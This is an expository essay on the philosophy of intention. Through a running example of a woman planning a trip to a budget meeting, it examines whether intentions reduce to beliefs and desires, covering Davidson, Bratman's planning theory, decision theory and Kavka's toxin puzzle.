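# How deliberation produces intentions, and whether intentions reduce to beliefs and desires

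## What an intention is, and why its relation to belief and desire is disputed

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. Many philosophers have tried to explain action without it, using only belief, which is how an agent takes the world to be, and desire, which is how the agent would like the world to be. Philosophers disagree about whether intention is a separate kind of state or just some combination of beliefs and desires. Designers of artificial agents face a practical version of this question when they choose what an agent should store.

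On Monday Nadia receives an invitation to a budget meeting on Friday morning in another town. She wants a say in the budget, but she also wants to spend Friday with her brother. She believes that the meeting will settle the budget and that the train takes two hours. She deliberates, weighing going against staying in order to settle what to do. By the evening she has decided to go. She now has a future-directed intention, which is an intention to do something later.

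On Tuesday Nadia works out which train to catch. On Wednesday a friend proposes breakfast on Friday, and Nadia declines without deliberating again about whether to go to the meeting. Her intention now belongs to a plan, a structure of intentions she has adopted. (She also knows how to get there by bus, but that is only a recipe, since she has not adopted it.) The plan is partial, because it fixes the end and the train but leaves what she will say at the meeting for later. Her commitment to the intention is the hold it has on her later reasoning and action. She doesn't constantly reconsider the intention, which would mean reopening the question and deliberating about it again, but she may do so if her brother falls ill on Thursday.

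Philosophers disagree about what state Nadia is in on Wednesday night, when she is asleep and doing nothing about the meeting. On the desire-belief reduction, her intention is just some complex of her desires and beliefs. Michael Bratman rejects this view. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued that we are planning creatures whose plans guide and coordinate what we do over time in ways that ordinary desires and beliefs do not, so the natural view is that intentions are distinct states. Bratman (1987) developed this idea into a book-length planning theory, and something close to it has since become the majority view among philosophers. In *What is an intention?*, Yaffe (2022) describes the dominant position as the view that intentions are mental representations of future states, governed by rational norms specific to intentions.

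### Three uses of one word

People speak of intention in three ways, and all three apply to Nadia. On Monday evening she intends to attend the meeting, though she has done nothing about it yet. On Friday she boards the train intentionally, and she does so with the further intention of attending the meeting. The word does not seem to change its meaning across these uses. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, contrasts it with "bank", which has separate senses. A theory of intention therefore has to explain what the three uses have in common, and the answer depends a good deal on which use the theorist considers first.

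G. E. M. Anscombe's short book *Intention* (1957), which set the terms of the modern debate, defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, where "Why?" is a request for the agent's reason. "He wanted coffee" gives a reason of this kind for walking out of a lecture, whereas a blown fuse is only a cause of the lights going out. If the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", the question does not apply, and the action was not intentional under that description. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. He is pumping to fill a house's cistern with water he knows to be poisoned, in order to kill the people inside. Each answer to "Why?" gives a further intention with which he does the thing before it.

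Anscombe wanted to start with what a person actually does. People can form an intention and then do nothing to carry it out, which tempts us to look for intention only in the mind and to consider action last. If we start with action, intention for the future needs no separate theory, because the question "Why?" applies to it too. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" is making a prediction if he backs it up with his record of failed exams, but expressing an intention if he answers "Why?" by saying that he wants to annoy his parents.

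Bratman reverses the order by starting with future-directed intentions. It sounds odd for someone turning the ignition key to say "I intend to start the car", and Bratman takes this as a hint that we most naturally speak of intending when we talk about the future. More important, future-directed intentions show most clearly how plans coordinate action. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had used the term "bare intention" for an intention the agent has not yet begun to act on. Bratman objects to the term because it obscures the fact that such an intention usually belongs to a plan.

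When an action is under way, there is a bodily movement to explain, and a desire and a belief can seem enough to explain it. On Wednesday night there is no movement, yet Nadia still intends to go, so it seems that something in her mind must preserve the decision until Friday. Some of Anscombe's followers resist this inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Michael Thompson and others hold that to intend to do something is already to be in progress towards doing it, however slight the progress. They point out that we say "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has taken a step. On their view an intention is not a mental state, so there is no question of which mental states compose it.

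The view has trouble with plans that need no preparation, such as a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. It has more trouble with someone who means to walk home by the shortest route but has unknowingly left it, because she can no longer be on the way to walking it. The intention in her head seems to be what still connects her steps to that route. Most philosophers since the late 1970s have therefore treated intending as a state of mind, and the dispute over its relation to belief and desire is among them.

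### The picture on which belief and desire suffice

Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, gives a main argument for reducing intention to belief and desire. If a mind takes in information and produces behaviour, then belief looks like the state that registers the input, and desire like the state that, added to belief, produces the output. Any other state should then be built from these two.

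The classic philosophical version comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Davidson held that a person acts for a reason when a "primary reason" causes the action. A primary reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, which may be anything from an urge to a sense of duty, and a belief that this particular action is of that kind. Davidson's example is a man who comes home in the dark, flips a switch, lights the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are all descriptions of one action. The man lights the room intentionally because he wants it lit and believes the switch will light it, but he does not alert the prowler intentionally, because the attitudes that caused his action had nothing to do with a prowler.

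Davidson holds that a desire and belief explain an action only if they cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber wanting a haircut. Larry would also like a cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. Both desires, with their matching beliefs, make the trip reasonable, but only the wish for a haircut explains it. On Davidson's view, this is because only that wish, with its matching belief, caused Larry to go. The attitudes must also cause the action in the right way. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on the rope, knows that letting go would do it, and is so unnerved by the thought that his grip slips. His desire and belief cause the very movement they give him reason to make, yet he does not let go intentionally. Davidson never claimed to have a full analysis, and Speaks (2004),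 in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, points out that the 1963 account gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally.

This account includes no state of intending. To say that the man flipped the switch "with the intention of" lighting the room is just to say that the relevant desire and belief caused the flipping. Ferrero, in *Intention*, counts this economy as a merit but identifies two gaps. Davidson's 1963 account leaves out the deliberation that may come before an action and handle conflicts among reasons. It also explains little about intentions for the future. A desire and a belief might set off a chain of causes that ends in an action days later, but nothing in the account guides the agent in between. The account fits Nadia boarding her train on Friday, but it hardly covers her on Wednesday night. Davidson came to accept that a person can intend something without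 having taken any step towards it, and by 1978 he identified intentions with a kind of evaluative judgement.

Decision theory offers a mathematical counterpart. Its central instruction is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of the option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over every possible outcome o

Here A is an act, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent performs A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that theorists often read the probabilities as the agent's degrees of belief, and nowadays typically read the utilities as a measure of the agent's preferences. Belief and desire are therefore both present, in numerical form. The same entry works through a choice that Nadia might face on her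 way to the station, whether to take an umbrella:

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 (wet) | 10 (dry, free) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take it. Now suppose she decides this on Thursday night, but by Friday morning the probability of rain has fallen to 0.4. Leaving the umbrella is now worth 6 and taking it is still worth 5. An agent who maximises expected utility at each moment leaves it at home, because the previous night's decision is not itself part of the calculation. The same holds for the meeting. Monday's decision can matter on Friday only if it has changed the outcomes, for example because she has paid for a ticket or her colleagues expect her. *Intentions and plans in decision and game theory* (2008)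 observes that *rational choice theory*, the wider body of work built on this idea, refers explicitly to actions, strategies, information, outcomes and preferences but not to intentions.

Davidson's early view and expected utility theory leave intention out for different reasons. Davidson was describing what an intentional action is, while expected utility theory, in the form given here, concerns how people ought to choose. Someone who accepts the theory can grant that Nadia has an intention on Wednesday but deny that having it should make any difference to her choice on Friday. In *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, van Hees and Roy (2007) ask whether decision-theoretic models adequately account for the way people settle on plans in advance and let those plans guide them.

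### A weak claim and a strong one

"Intention is irreducible" can mean two things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

There is a good case for the weak claim that an intention is not an ordinary desire plus a belief. Bratman notes that a person can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that there is no time for both. Someone who intends to do both, with the same knowledge, is irrational. Nadia's two wishes for Friday were likewise harmless, but she could not sensibly have kept both as intentions. Adding a belief about means does not turn a desire into an intention. Nadia wanted to see her brother and knew how to get to his house, but she did not intend to go there.

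The strong claim, that no complex of desires and beliefs is an intention, however structured, is much harder to establish. Speaks remarks that the usual objections rely on differences between intention and desire, or between intention and belief, and that it is not obvious how they apply to elaborate combinations. The basketball case shows the difficulty. Suppose that intending to play includes believing that one will play. Then anyone who intends both to play and to finish the paper, while knowing that both cannot happen, has inconsistent beliefs, and the fault that was supposed to distinguish intention is a familiar fault in belief. Bratman replies that intending does not require such a belief. A forgetful cyclist can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home without believing that he will remember to. But this is a new argument, and it counts only against reductions that include that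 belief. Gilbert Harman defended irreducibility on the ground that nobody had ever suggested a plausible reduction. Speaks replies that refuting candidates one at a time does not show that nobody has overlooked a better one.

A defender of the reduction can therefore accept the weak claim and give up very little of their position. The strong claim also differs from the claim that separate intentions are useful, since an engineer may have excellent reasons to give an agent a separate store of adopted plans even if some complicated arrangement of desires and beliefs could do the same job.

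### Why limited time matters

Nadia could have deliberated about Friday all week, but the cheap tickets would have sold out and her other work would have waited. She is a resource-bounded agent, one whose reasoning takes time during which the world can change. An imaginary agent who could instantly compare every option at any moment would have much less reason to settle a question, because reconsidering it would take no time.

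Roy (2005) argues in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?* that, for ideal agents, game theory already has what it needs in the concept of a strategy, which specifies a choice for each situation the agent might face. But for agents with limited reasoning powers, constructing the decision problem is as important as solving it, and a plan helps them construct it. Once Nadia intends to attend, for example, breakfast with a friend in her own town is no longer among the options she has to compare.

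Because time is limited, an agent needs something that keeps a settled question closed. This does not show that intentions don't reduce to beliefs and desires, since a stable desire not to reopen the question might be enough. Sergio Tenenbaum goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Every action takes time, even crossing a street, and he argues that the rational requirements on carrying out a plan are the same as those on any action in progress. If so, a theory of practical rationality does not need a special state of future-directed intention.

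Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this dispute. Philosophers can find a case that a proposed reduction gets wrong, or propose a reduction that handles all the known cases. A formal logic can be used to test whether intention, defined from belief and desire, obeys the norms that people expect of it. A definition that succeeded would be direct evidence against the strong claim. Agent designs and simulations can show how useful intentions are by revealing when an agent short of time does better by sticking to its plan and when it does worse. Experiments can measure whether people hold to a goal longer than their expected rewards would justify. That would count against the momentary maximiser as a description of human beings, though a suitably complicated set of desires might still explain the result. Working systems can show whether explicit plans are still useful outside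 the laboratory, where the world changes while the agent is thinking.

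## How deliberation ends in an intention

After weighing her reasons on Monday, Nadia judged that going to the meeting was better than staying with her brother, and then she decided to go. In this description the judgement and the decision are separate steps, but in an ordinary case it is hard to find anything that happens between them. Once Nadia is convinced that going is best, she seems to have nothing left to do to reach a decision.

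If the decision adds nothing to the judgement, an intention may simply be an evaluation, as Davidson came to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this evaluation as "an all-out, unconditional judgement that the action is desirable". While Nadia is deliberating, she makes only conditional judgements: going is desirable in so far as it gives her a say, and staying is desirable in so far as she would see her brother. When she judges unconditionally that going is desirable, her deliberation is over and, on Davidson's view, she intends to go, provided she does not believe that going is impossible. Ties and weakness of will both suggest that deciding involves more than making this judgement.

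### Ties

In a story that philosophers link with the fourteenth-century logician Jean Buridan, a hungry ass starves midway between two equal bales of hay because nothing favours one over the other. People easily choose in such cases. Suppose Nadia finds two trains, at 7.10 and 7.20, which cost the same and both arrive in good time. She sees no reason to prefer either, but she decides on the 7.10 and now intends to take it. She still judges the trains equally good, so her decision must have added something to that judgement. Bratman counts this ability to settle on one of several equally attractive options among the marks of a planning creature.

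Bratman also used ties to object to Davidson. If the all-out judgement is that the 7.10 is better than any alternative, Nadia does not make it, so Davidson must deny that she can intend to take that train. If the judgement is only that the 7.10 is no worse than the others, she makes the same judgement about the 7.20. She would then intend to take both trains, knowing that she can catch only one. That would be irrational, even though it is not irrational to think both trains equally good.

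A defender of the desire-belief view can reply that a small change in desire is enough to break a tie. Perhaps Nadia noticed the 7.10 first and warmed to it slightly, or she grew tired of the timetable and wanted whichever train she was thinking of at that moment. This reply is hard to refute, because one can always suppose a difference too small for the agent to notice. But Nadia then sets her alarm for the 7.10 and tells a colleague when to meet her. If only a slight preference favoured the 7.10, an equally slight preference for the 7.20 an hour later should make her reconsider, and it doesn't. The defender therefore has to add something that stops her from reconsidering, such as a standing desire not to reopen the question.

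Another reply is that Nadia merely picks a train, as a shopper takes one of fifty identical tins. Nobody supposes that the shopper performs a special act of deciding in favour of that tin. A hand was moving towards the shelf anyway, and some small event in the nervous system sent it to one tin and not another. This is plausible for the shopper, but Nadia picks on Tuesday and will not board until Friday. Her picking leaves her in a state that lasts for three days and shapes what she does in the meantime. So picking looks like one way of forming an intention, and calling it picking does not remove the intention. (Experimenters have since built navigation games on the pattern of Buridan's ass to see how people settle on one of two equal goals.)

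A person can judge two options equally good and still form an intention to take one of them. Such ties are good evidence that an intention is not a comparative judgement of value. They are weaker evidence against reducing intentions to desires, since a person's desires can change while their judgements stay the same.

### Weakness of will

A smoker can conclude that he ought to quit and still decide to carry on smoking. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. If deciding to do something were the same as judging it best, he could not do this, because he would have to judge both quitting and smoking to be the better option.

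Davidson answered that the smoker does make both judgements, and that they do not conflict. The smoker judges that quitting is better given all the considerations he takes to be relevant, and he judges unconditionally that smoking is better. Because the first judgement is relative to those considerations, it does not contradict the second, much as a detective can say that the evidence so far points to the butler while believing that the butler is innocent. The smoker's intention corresponds to his unconditional judgement.

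The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this answer has convinced few philosophers. A smoker may understand that one option is better than another if and only if the balance of reasons favours it. If he also thinks the balance of reasons favours quitting, he must think outright that quitting is better, yet he may still not intend to quit. Davidson would have to say that the smoker is confused about what he believes, but many weak-willed people seem to see their situation quite clearly.

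Weakness of will is much less of a problem for someone who reduces intention to ordinary desire and belief. The smoker craves a cigarette and believes the one in his hand will satisfy the craving. If the craving is stronger than his wish to quit, a desire-belief theorist expects him to go on smoking, whatever he thinks best. Weakness of will therefore shows that intending differs from judging best, but an intention could still be just the strongest desire.

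### The toxin puzzle

An example in *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) suggests that people are not free to intend whatever they like, even if they can decide between equally good options and against their own judgement. A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but have no lasting effects. He will pay her one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m. tomorrow. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind once it arrives.

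Suppose he makes the offer to Nadia. She would happily put up with a day's illness for a million dollars, so fear of the toxin is not what stands in her way. There are four possible outcomes:

| | She drinks the toxin | She does not drink it |
|---|---|---|
| At midnight she intended to drink | $1 million, ill for a day | $1 million, not ill |
| At midnight she did not intend to drink | No money, ill for a day | No money, not ill |

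She is better off in the top row than in the bottom one, which gives her an excellent reason to intend to drink. But in either row she is better off not drinking. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning as a numbered argument, which in a slightly shorter form runs:

1. By the afternoon Nadia will either have the money or not, and nothing she does then can change that.
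2. So she will have no good reason to drink the toxin, and the pain will give her a substantial reason not to.
3. She knows this at midnight.
4. Nobody can intend to do what she believes she will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
5. So Nadia cannot intend at midnight to drink the toxin, and she cannot win the money.

In Kavka's story, someone tries to get round this. She first plans to take the money without drinking the toxin, but sees that a person with that plan at midnight does not intend to drink. So she resolves to drink, until she remembers that the bank will have completed the payment hours earlier. She considers intending tonight and changing her mind in the morning, but then at most she intends to intend. She could give herself a reason to drink by arranging that, if she doesn't, a hitman will kill her or all her assets will go to the political party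 she likes least. But the contract forbids such outside incentives, along with hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters "I will drink that toxin" over and over.

Kavka concludes from the failure of Nadia's muttering that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and that they are "only partly volitional". If an intention were an inner performance or a command to oneself, she would only have to watch the clock and perform it at midnight. But people need reasons for the action itself, so they cannot intend whatever it would be useful to intend, just as they cannot believe whatever it would be useful to believe without evidence. On this view, Nadia can choose what to intend only in the sense that she can choose what to do.

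### Benefits that come from intending

Kavka's view needs some adjustment, because people do seem to form intentions for the sake of having them. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, collects several examples. In one, a person decides now between two later courses of action to put the matter out of mind and get on with an important task. Nadia might settle on the 7.10 for this reason. She would benefit from having decided even if a strike cancelled the train.

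According to Rudy-Hiller, Bratman accepts that an agent may take such benefits into account as long as she expects that it will be rational to carry out the intention when the time comes. Taking the 7.10 meets this condition, since it is as good a train as any, but drinking the toxin does not. Bratman also holds that whether it is rational to stick to a plan depends partly on whether the agent would later regret having done so, and Nadia would certainly regret drinking the toxin, since the money would already be in her account. Levy reports that, in his 1987 book, Bratman added that the prize gives her good reason to *cause* herself to have the intention, which is not the same as a reason to intend. She might therefore visit a hypnotist if the contract allowed it, but she cannot reach the intention by deliberating about whether to drink.

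### A rational agent who drinks

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen reject step 2 of the argument. They hold that a rational agent could form the intention to drink the toxin and would then drink it.

Gauthier (1994) begins his case in *Assure and Threaten* with a farmer whose crops will be ready next week, a week before his neighbour's. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he does not care about his neighbour, so once she has helped him he will gain nothing by helping her. She is a good judge of sincerity and can work this out, so she refuses to help and they both harvest alone. The farmer would have been better off giving a sincere assurance and keeping it, but he cannot give one if he knows he will have no reason to keep it.

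Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. On Gauthier's view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the actions it recommends and those it makes possible. The farmer should therefore compare whole courses of action. Giving the assurance and keeping it is better than harvesting alone. Giving it sincerely and then breaking it would be better still, and this could happen, but he cannot choose it as a single course, because someone who plans to break an assurance is not sincere in giving it.

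The same reasoning applies to the toxin. Nadia's best course is to intend to drink and then drink, so tomorrow it will be rational for her to drink. Some may think this is mad, but Gauthier replies that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". He asks us to imagine that she could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. If this would convince the donor, the million would be worth the bad night and the day's illness. But she could get the same million without the bad night by simply making up her mind to drink.

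The couch argument overlooks the fact that the straps take away Nadia's choice in the morning. Without them she has to choose again, and the dispute is about what she has reason to do at that point. Levy raises a related objection to Gauthier, who ranks courses of action by comparing their outcomes. If we compare drinking with not drinking in the same way, not drinking has the better outcome. Nadia may well do better in life by sticking to good courses of action, but it doesn't follow that every step in a good course is rational.

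Parfit (2001) describes a man who once made himself disposed to ignore threats, which saved his life. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. Parfit argues that, on Gauthier's view, the man should keep the coconut and die, because he has already gained more from the disposition than he will now lose by acting on it. Gauthier does allow an agent to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, but this exception doesn't apply to the man, who would have died long ago without the disposition.

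McClennen calls his proposal *resolute choice*. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and keeps to it if nothing unforeseen happens. A "sophisticated" agent, by contrast, adopts only plans that she expects to prefer when the time comes to carry them out. *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993) argues that the standard theory of rational choice makes people settle for a second-best outcome, because they cannot treat a rule as a real constraint on what they do. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that an agent must be able to defend the plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it, so she is not deferring blindly to her past self. She can defend it both times because coordinating her choices over time saves resources that she values on both occasions.

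That defence works well when breaking the plan would waste something the agent still cares about. It is much weaker in the toxin case. In the afternoon, Nadia can agree that she is better off than if she had never made the plan, but she would save nothing by drinking the toxin. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, quotes Bratman's objection that resolute choice does not do justice to the fact that agents are "temporally and causally located". When Nadia acts in the afternoon, she can affect only what comes after.

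Gauthier and McClennen give agents much more freedom over their intentions than Kavka does. On their view, Nadia could form any intention worth having, provided it would still be worth having if she carried it out. But Gauthier agrees with Kavka that she cannot intend to do what she believes will be irrational. She wins the money only because she expects to drink, and she then suffers a day's illness that Kavka's agent would avoid.

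### A man who can win the prize

Step 4 is also open to doubt. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) describes a man called Ted. An evil genius is determined to make Ted drink any non-fatal liquid toxin in his vicinity, so Ted will drink the billionaire's toxin whatever he intends, and the only open question is whether he will do it intentionally. Ted also has such a reliable memory and will that he never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to be ill anyway and might as well be paid for it. He settles on stirring the toxin into a milk shake and drinking it at 12.01 the next day. He knows he will have no reason to drink it, but he will have no reason to give up the intention either, since giving it up would not spare him the illness.

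If Ted really intends to drink, then an intention need not rest on reasons for the action, and Kavka's explanation of the puzzle is wrong. Mele's explanation is that a person cannot intend to do something while convinced that she will not even try. Nadia has this conviction about drinking the toxin, but Ted does not. On this account, our beliefs about our own future conduct limit which intentions we can choose, and reasons matter because they usually determine what we can expect ourselves to do.

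Weakness of will points in the same direction as Ted's case, which may be too odd to tell us much about anyone else. The smoker intends to have another cigarette though he sees no good reason to, all things considered, and some people may intend an action that they think has nothing to be said for it. Rudy-Hiller takes both kinds of case to show that intending an action does not require a reason that would *justify* it, only that the agent does not believe she will lack a *motive* that could explain her doing it intentionally. The smoker's craving is such a motive. Nadia can foresee no motive for drinking the toxin once the money is in the bank, so she cannot expect herself to try.

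This explains ordinary people well but Ted less well, since he has no craving for toxin. Rudy-Hiller has to say that Ted's motive is the intention itself, which he has no reason to revoke, and admits that this is hard to accept. Even if an intention can supply its own motive, Nadia's case is different, because by the afternoon she will have an excellent reason to revoke her intention, since she will then avoid being ill.

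The cases are more consistent than they first appear. People can settle a tie as they please because each option already has enough to be said for it, and they can intend what they think is worse if they have some motive for doing it. In the toxin case, Nadia has neither a reason nor a motive to drink, only a reward for having the intention at midnight. Her failure to form that intention counts against the idea that an intention is a command we give ourselves, but not against the desire-belief reduction. If intending to drink were just wanting to drink and believing that one will, we should expect her to fail, because at midnight she neither wants to drink the toxin nor believes that she will.

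### From ends to means

Most deliberation is about how to carry out something already decided. Limited time is one reason for deciding early and leaving the details until later. Another, which Bratman (1998) gives in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, is that people need to be able to predict their own actions in order to organise them.

When Nadia looks at the timetable on Tuesday, she deliberates again, but about a narrower question. On Monday she asked whether to go, and her wish to see her brother counted against going. Now she takes it as settled that she will go and asks how. She considers only the trains and the bus that would get her to the meeting by Friday morning, and compares them by cost, comfort and arrival time. She leaves her brother out of the comparison unless one of the trains would also let her see him. When she decides on the 7.10, she forms a new intention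 as a means of carrying out the old one.

The new intention raises further questions. Nadia has to get to the station by ten past seven, so on Thursday night she must choose between walking and taking a taxi. She does not have to answer every question at once, but she must answer each in time to act on the answer. Eventually she reaches steps she can take without further thought, such as putting on her coat, and can stop deliberating.

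Deliberating about means can also lead someone to reconsider the end. If Nadia finds on Thursday that a strike has stopped both the trains and the buses, she may look for someone to drive her. She cannot rationally keep intending to attend the meeting while believing that she must find a lift to get there and not intending to find one. She can avoid this combination equally well by intending to find a lift or by giving up the meeting. If she thinks a lift would cost more than the meeting is worth, she has reason to reconsider whether to attend, which she had settled on Monday.

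## The work that intentions do and desires do not

Nadia's decision to attend the meeting affects much of what she thinks about for the rest of the week. The planning theory in Bratman's 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, starts from effects like this. In 1984 Bratman had called the argument against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs "only indirect", because it mainly describes what future-directed intentions do for people who plan.

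### Nadia's Friday

By Wednesday Nadia has three appointments on Friday. The budget meeting runs from ten until noon. She is having lunch nearby at a quarter past twelve with Omar, a former colleague, and seeing her dentist at four, back in her own town. She has not yet worked out how to get home. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman describes a similar case in which he intends to fly home on Sunday evening, plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, and still has to find a way to the airport.

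Nadia could arrange the lunch only because she had already decided to attend the meeting. When Omar suggested the lunch, she assumed she would be in town and reasoned from that assumption much as she would from a timetable. Omar relied on the same assumption when he booked the table. If Nadia had merely wanted to attend, neither of them could have relied on her being in town, because she also wanted to spend Friday with her brother.

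Her intentions also give her problems to solve. She intends to be at the dentist's at four and will be in another town at lunchtime, so she needs a way back. In Bratman's terms the intention "poses a problem" of means, and the problem determines which options are relevant. Nadia finds four:

| Way home | Leaves | Arrives | Clashes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift from a colleague | 12.00 | 1.45 | Lunch with Omar |
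| Train | 1.30 | 3.30 | Nothing |
| Bus | 1.35 | 3.50 | Nothing |
| Later train | 2.30 | 4.30 | The dentist |

The lift is free and comfortable, and the later train would allow a longer lunch. Nadia drops both without weighing these advantages, because each clashes with something she already intends. Bratman calls this a "filter of admissibility", and he and his colleagues later built such a filter into a design for artificial agents. Nadia then compares the early train with the bus, and for this she relies on her ordinary desires and beliefs. She wants to save money, dislikes buses, and believes the train is more punctual, and she settles on the train. Her earlier intentions determined which options she compared, but they didn't count for or against either one.

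An intention normally controls what someone does once they see that the time to act has come. A desire can also influence what someone does, but other desires may outweigh it, and it may never lead to action. At a quarter past one on Friday, Nadia sees the time and leaves for the station without needing to decide again. If the train goes from a different platform, she walks to that one, and if she just misses it, she runs for the bus.

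None of this would work if Nadia kept reopening the question. Her default is to leave an intention alone, but how she should respond to news depends on the news. If the dentist cancels, she can no longer keep the appointment and has to reconsider. If Omar mentions that he is bringing some old photographs, she has another reason to go to the lunch she already planned and no need to reconsider. Learning that the restaurant costs more than she thought falls between these cases. Bratman holds that such news may prompt a rational person to reconsider but doesn't always oblige her to, even if she would have chosen differently had she known it at the start.

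### Two demands on plans

Filtering and problem-solving correspond to two demands that Bratman makes of a rational planner. One demand, *strong consistency*, concerns how an agent's intentions fit with one another and with her beliefs. Let I be everything she intends and B everything she believes.

- Her intentions are *weakly consistent* if everything in I could come about together.
- They are *strongly consistent* if everything in I could come about together while everything in B is true.

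Suppose Nadia intended both to take the 2.30 train and to be at the dentist's at four. These intentions are weakly consistent, since a faster train would allow her to do both, but they are not strongly consistent, because she believes the journey takes two hours. Bratman demands strong consistency for a practical reason: people form intentions for the future largely to coordinate what they do, and a plan can coordinate their actions only if they could carry it out were their beliefs true. The demand holds "other things equal", so it allows for exceptions.

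*Means-end coherence* limits what a plan can leave out. In *Moore on Intention and Volition* (1994), Bratman says that an agent's sub-plans must at any time be at least as extensive as she believes is then required to do what she plans. Nadia can leave her journey home undecided on Wednesday without fault, but by half past one on Friday she must settle it or give up the dentist.

The demand needs some care, because people don't have to intend everything that their ends depend on. John Broome imagines someone who intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and must wake at six to do it, but whose neighbour's donkey brays at six every morning. He need not intend to wake at six, since he will wake anyway. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, quotes Broome's more exact version, which in plainer words requires an agent to intend a means *m* if:

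1. she intends an end *e*;
2. she believes that *e* will not come about without *m*; and
3. she believes that *m* will not come about unless she intends it now.

The word "now" in the third condition allows Nadia to wait until Friday.

Desires do not have to meet either demand. Bratman's basketball player can want both to play and to finish his paper, but he would violate strong consistency if he intended both while knowing he has time for only one. Bratman (2016) also notes that it is not uncommon to desire an end without desiring the means. Nadia, for example, wants her tooth repaired but has no desire for the drill.

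The difference comes from the roles that desires and intentions play in deliberation. A desire gives the agent something to weigh, and much of the purpose of deliberation is to settle conflicts between desires. By the time she has an intention, she has finished weighing and begun to make plans that depend on the result. If two of her intentions conflict, at least one of those plans will fail. This is also why rational intentions have to combine. If Nadia can rationally intend to have lunch and rationally intend to see the dentist, it should be rational for her to intend to do both. Her desires need not combine in this way, since she can want tea and want coffee without wanting to have both.

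Some philosophers doubt that these demands have any authority of their own. Calling someone's inconsistent plans irrational may seem fussy if the plans do no harm, and Niko Kolodny has suggested that the supposed norm amounts to "psychic tidiness". Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, concedes that the general benefits of planning do not fully explain why an agent should be consistent in a particular case, but adds that the norms track conditions an agent must meet to govern herself. Even if this answer fails, the distinction between intention and desire could survive, because people tend to revise one of two intentions when they notice that they clash, but show no such tendency with desires.

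### From a different role to a different state

Bratman's argument for irreducibility can now take a numbered form:

1. Adult human beings plan. They settle on partial plans in advance and use them to organise later thought and action.
2. In planning, an intention supplies assumptions, poses problems of means, screens out incompatible options, controls conduct when the time comes and resists reconsideration. A rational planner also keeps her intentions strongly consistent and means-end coherent.
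3. Ordinary desires and beliefs do not do all of this, and desires do not have to meet the two demands.
4. So an intention plays a different role in the mind from ordinary desires and beliefs.
5. The role that a state of mind plays makes it the kind of state it is.
6. So an intention is a different state from ordinary desires and beliefs, and does not reduce to them.

Premise 5 supports the inference from "plays a different role" to "is a different state". *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends* explicitly assumes the same premise, that intentions "are constituted by their functional role". In Bratman's version, the case for a distinctive state depends on finding its place in a system that explains how people's surroundings lead to their behaviour. Not every regularity involving intentions helps show what intention is. If people who formed intentions in winter always became nervous, that regularity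 would not help, because the nervousness would have nothing to do with what they intended. By contrast, when Nadia intends to be at the dentist's at four, the content of her intention explains why she looks up trains that arrive before four.

Most defenders of the desire-belief reduction can accept premise 5, since they tend to explain belief and desire by what these states do. Someone could reject the premise on the ground that states of mind differ in what they are made of or how they feel, but a better reply is that a complex of desires and beliefs might play the role of an intention even though no ordinary desire or belief in it does. Similarly, a pile of books can hold a door open though no single book in the pile is heavy enough.

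The argument therefore supports the weak claim, that an intention is not just an ordinary desire plus a belief. The strong claim needs a further premise, that no complex of desires and beliefs, however elaborate, could play an intention's role. Bratman doesn't try to prove this, but says that once the planning theory is in place, "little reason remains" for attempting a reduction. This fairly challenges those who assumed from the start that belief and desire must be enough. It has less force against someone who has worked out a complex that seems to fill the role, as several philosophers have tried to do.

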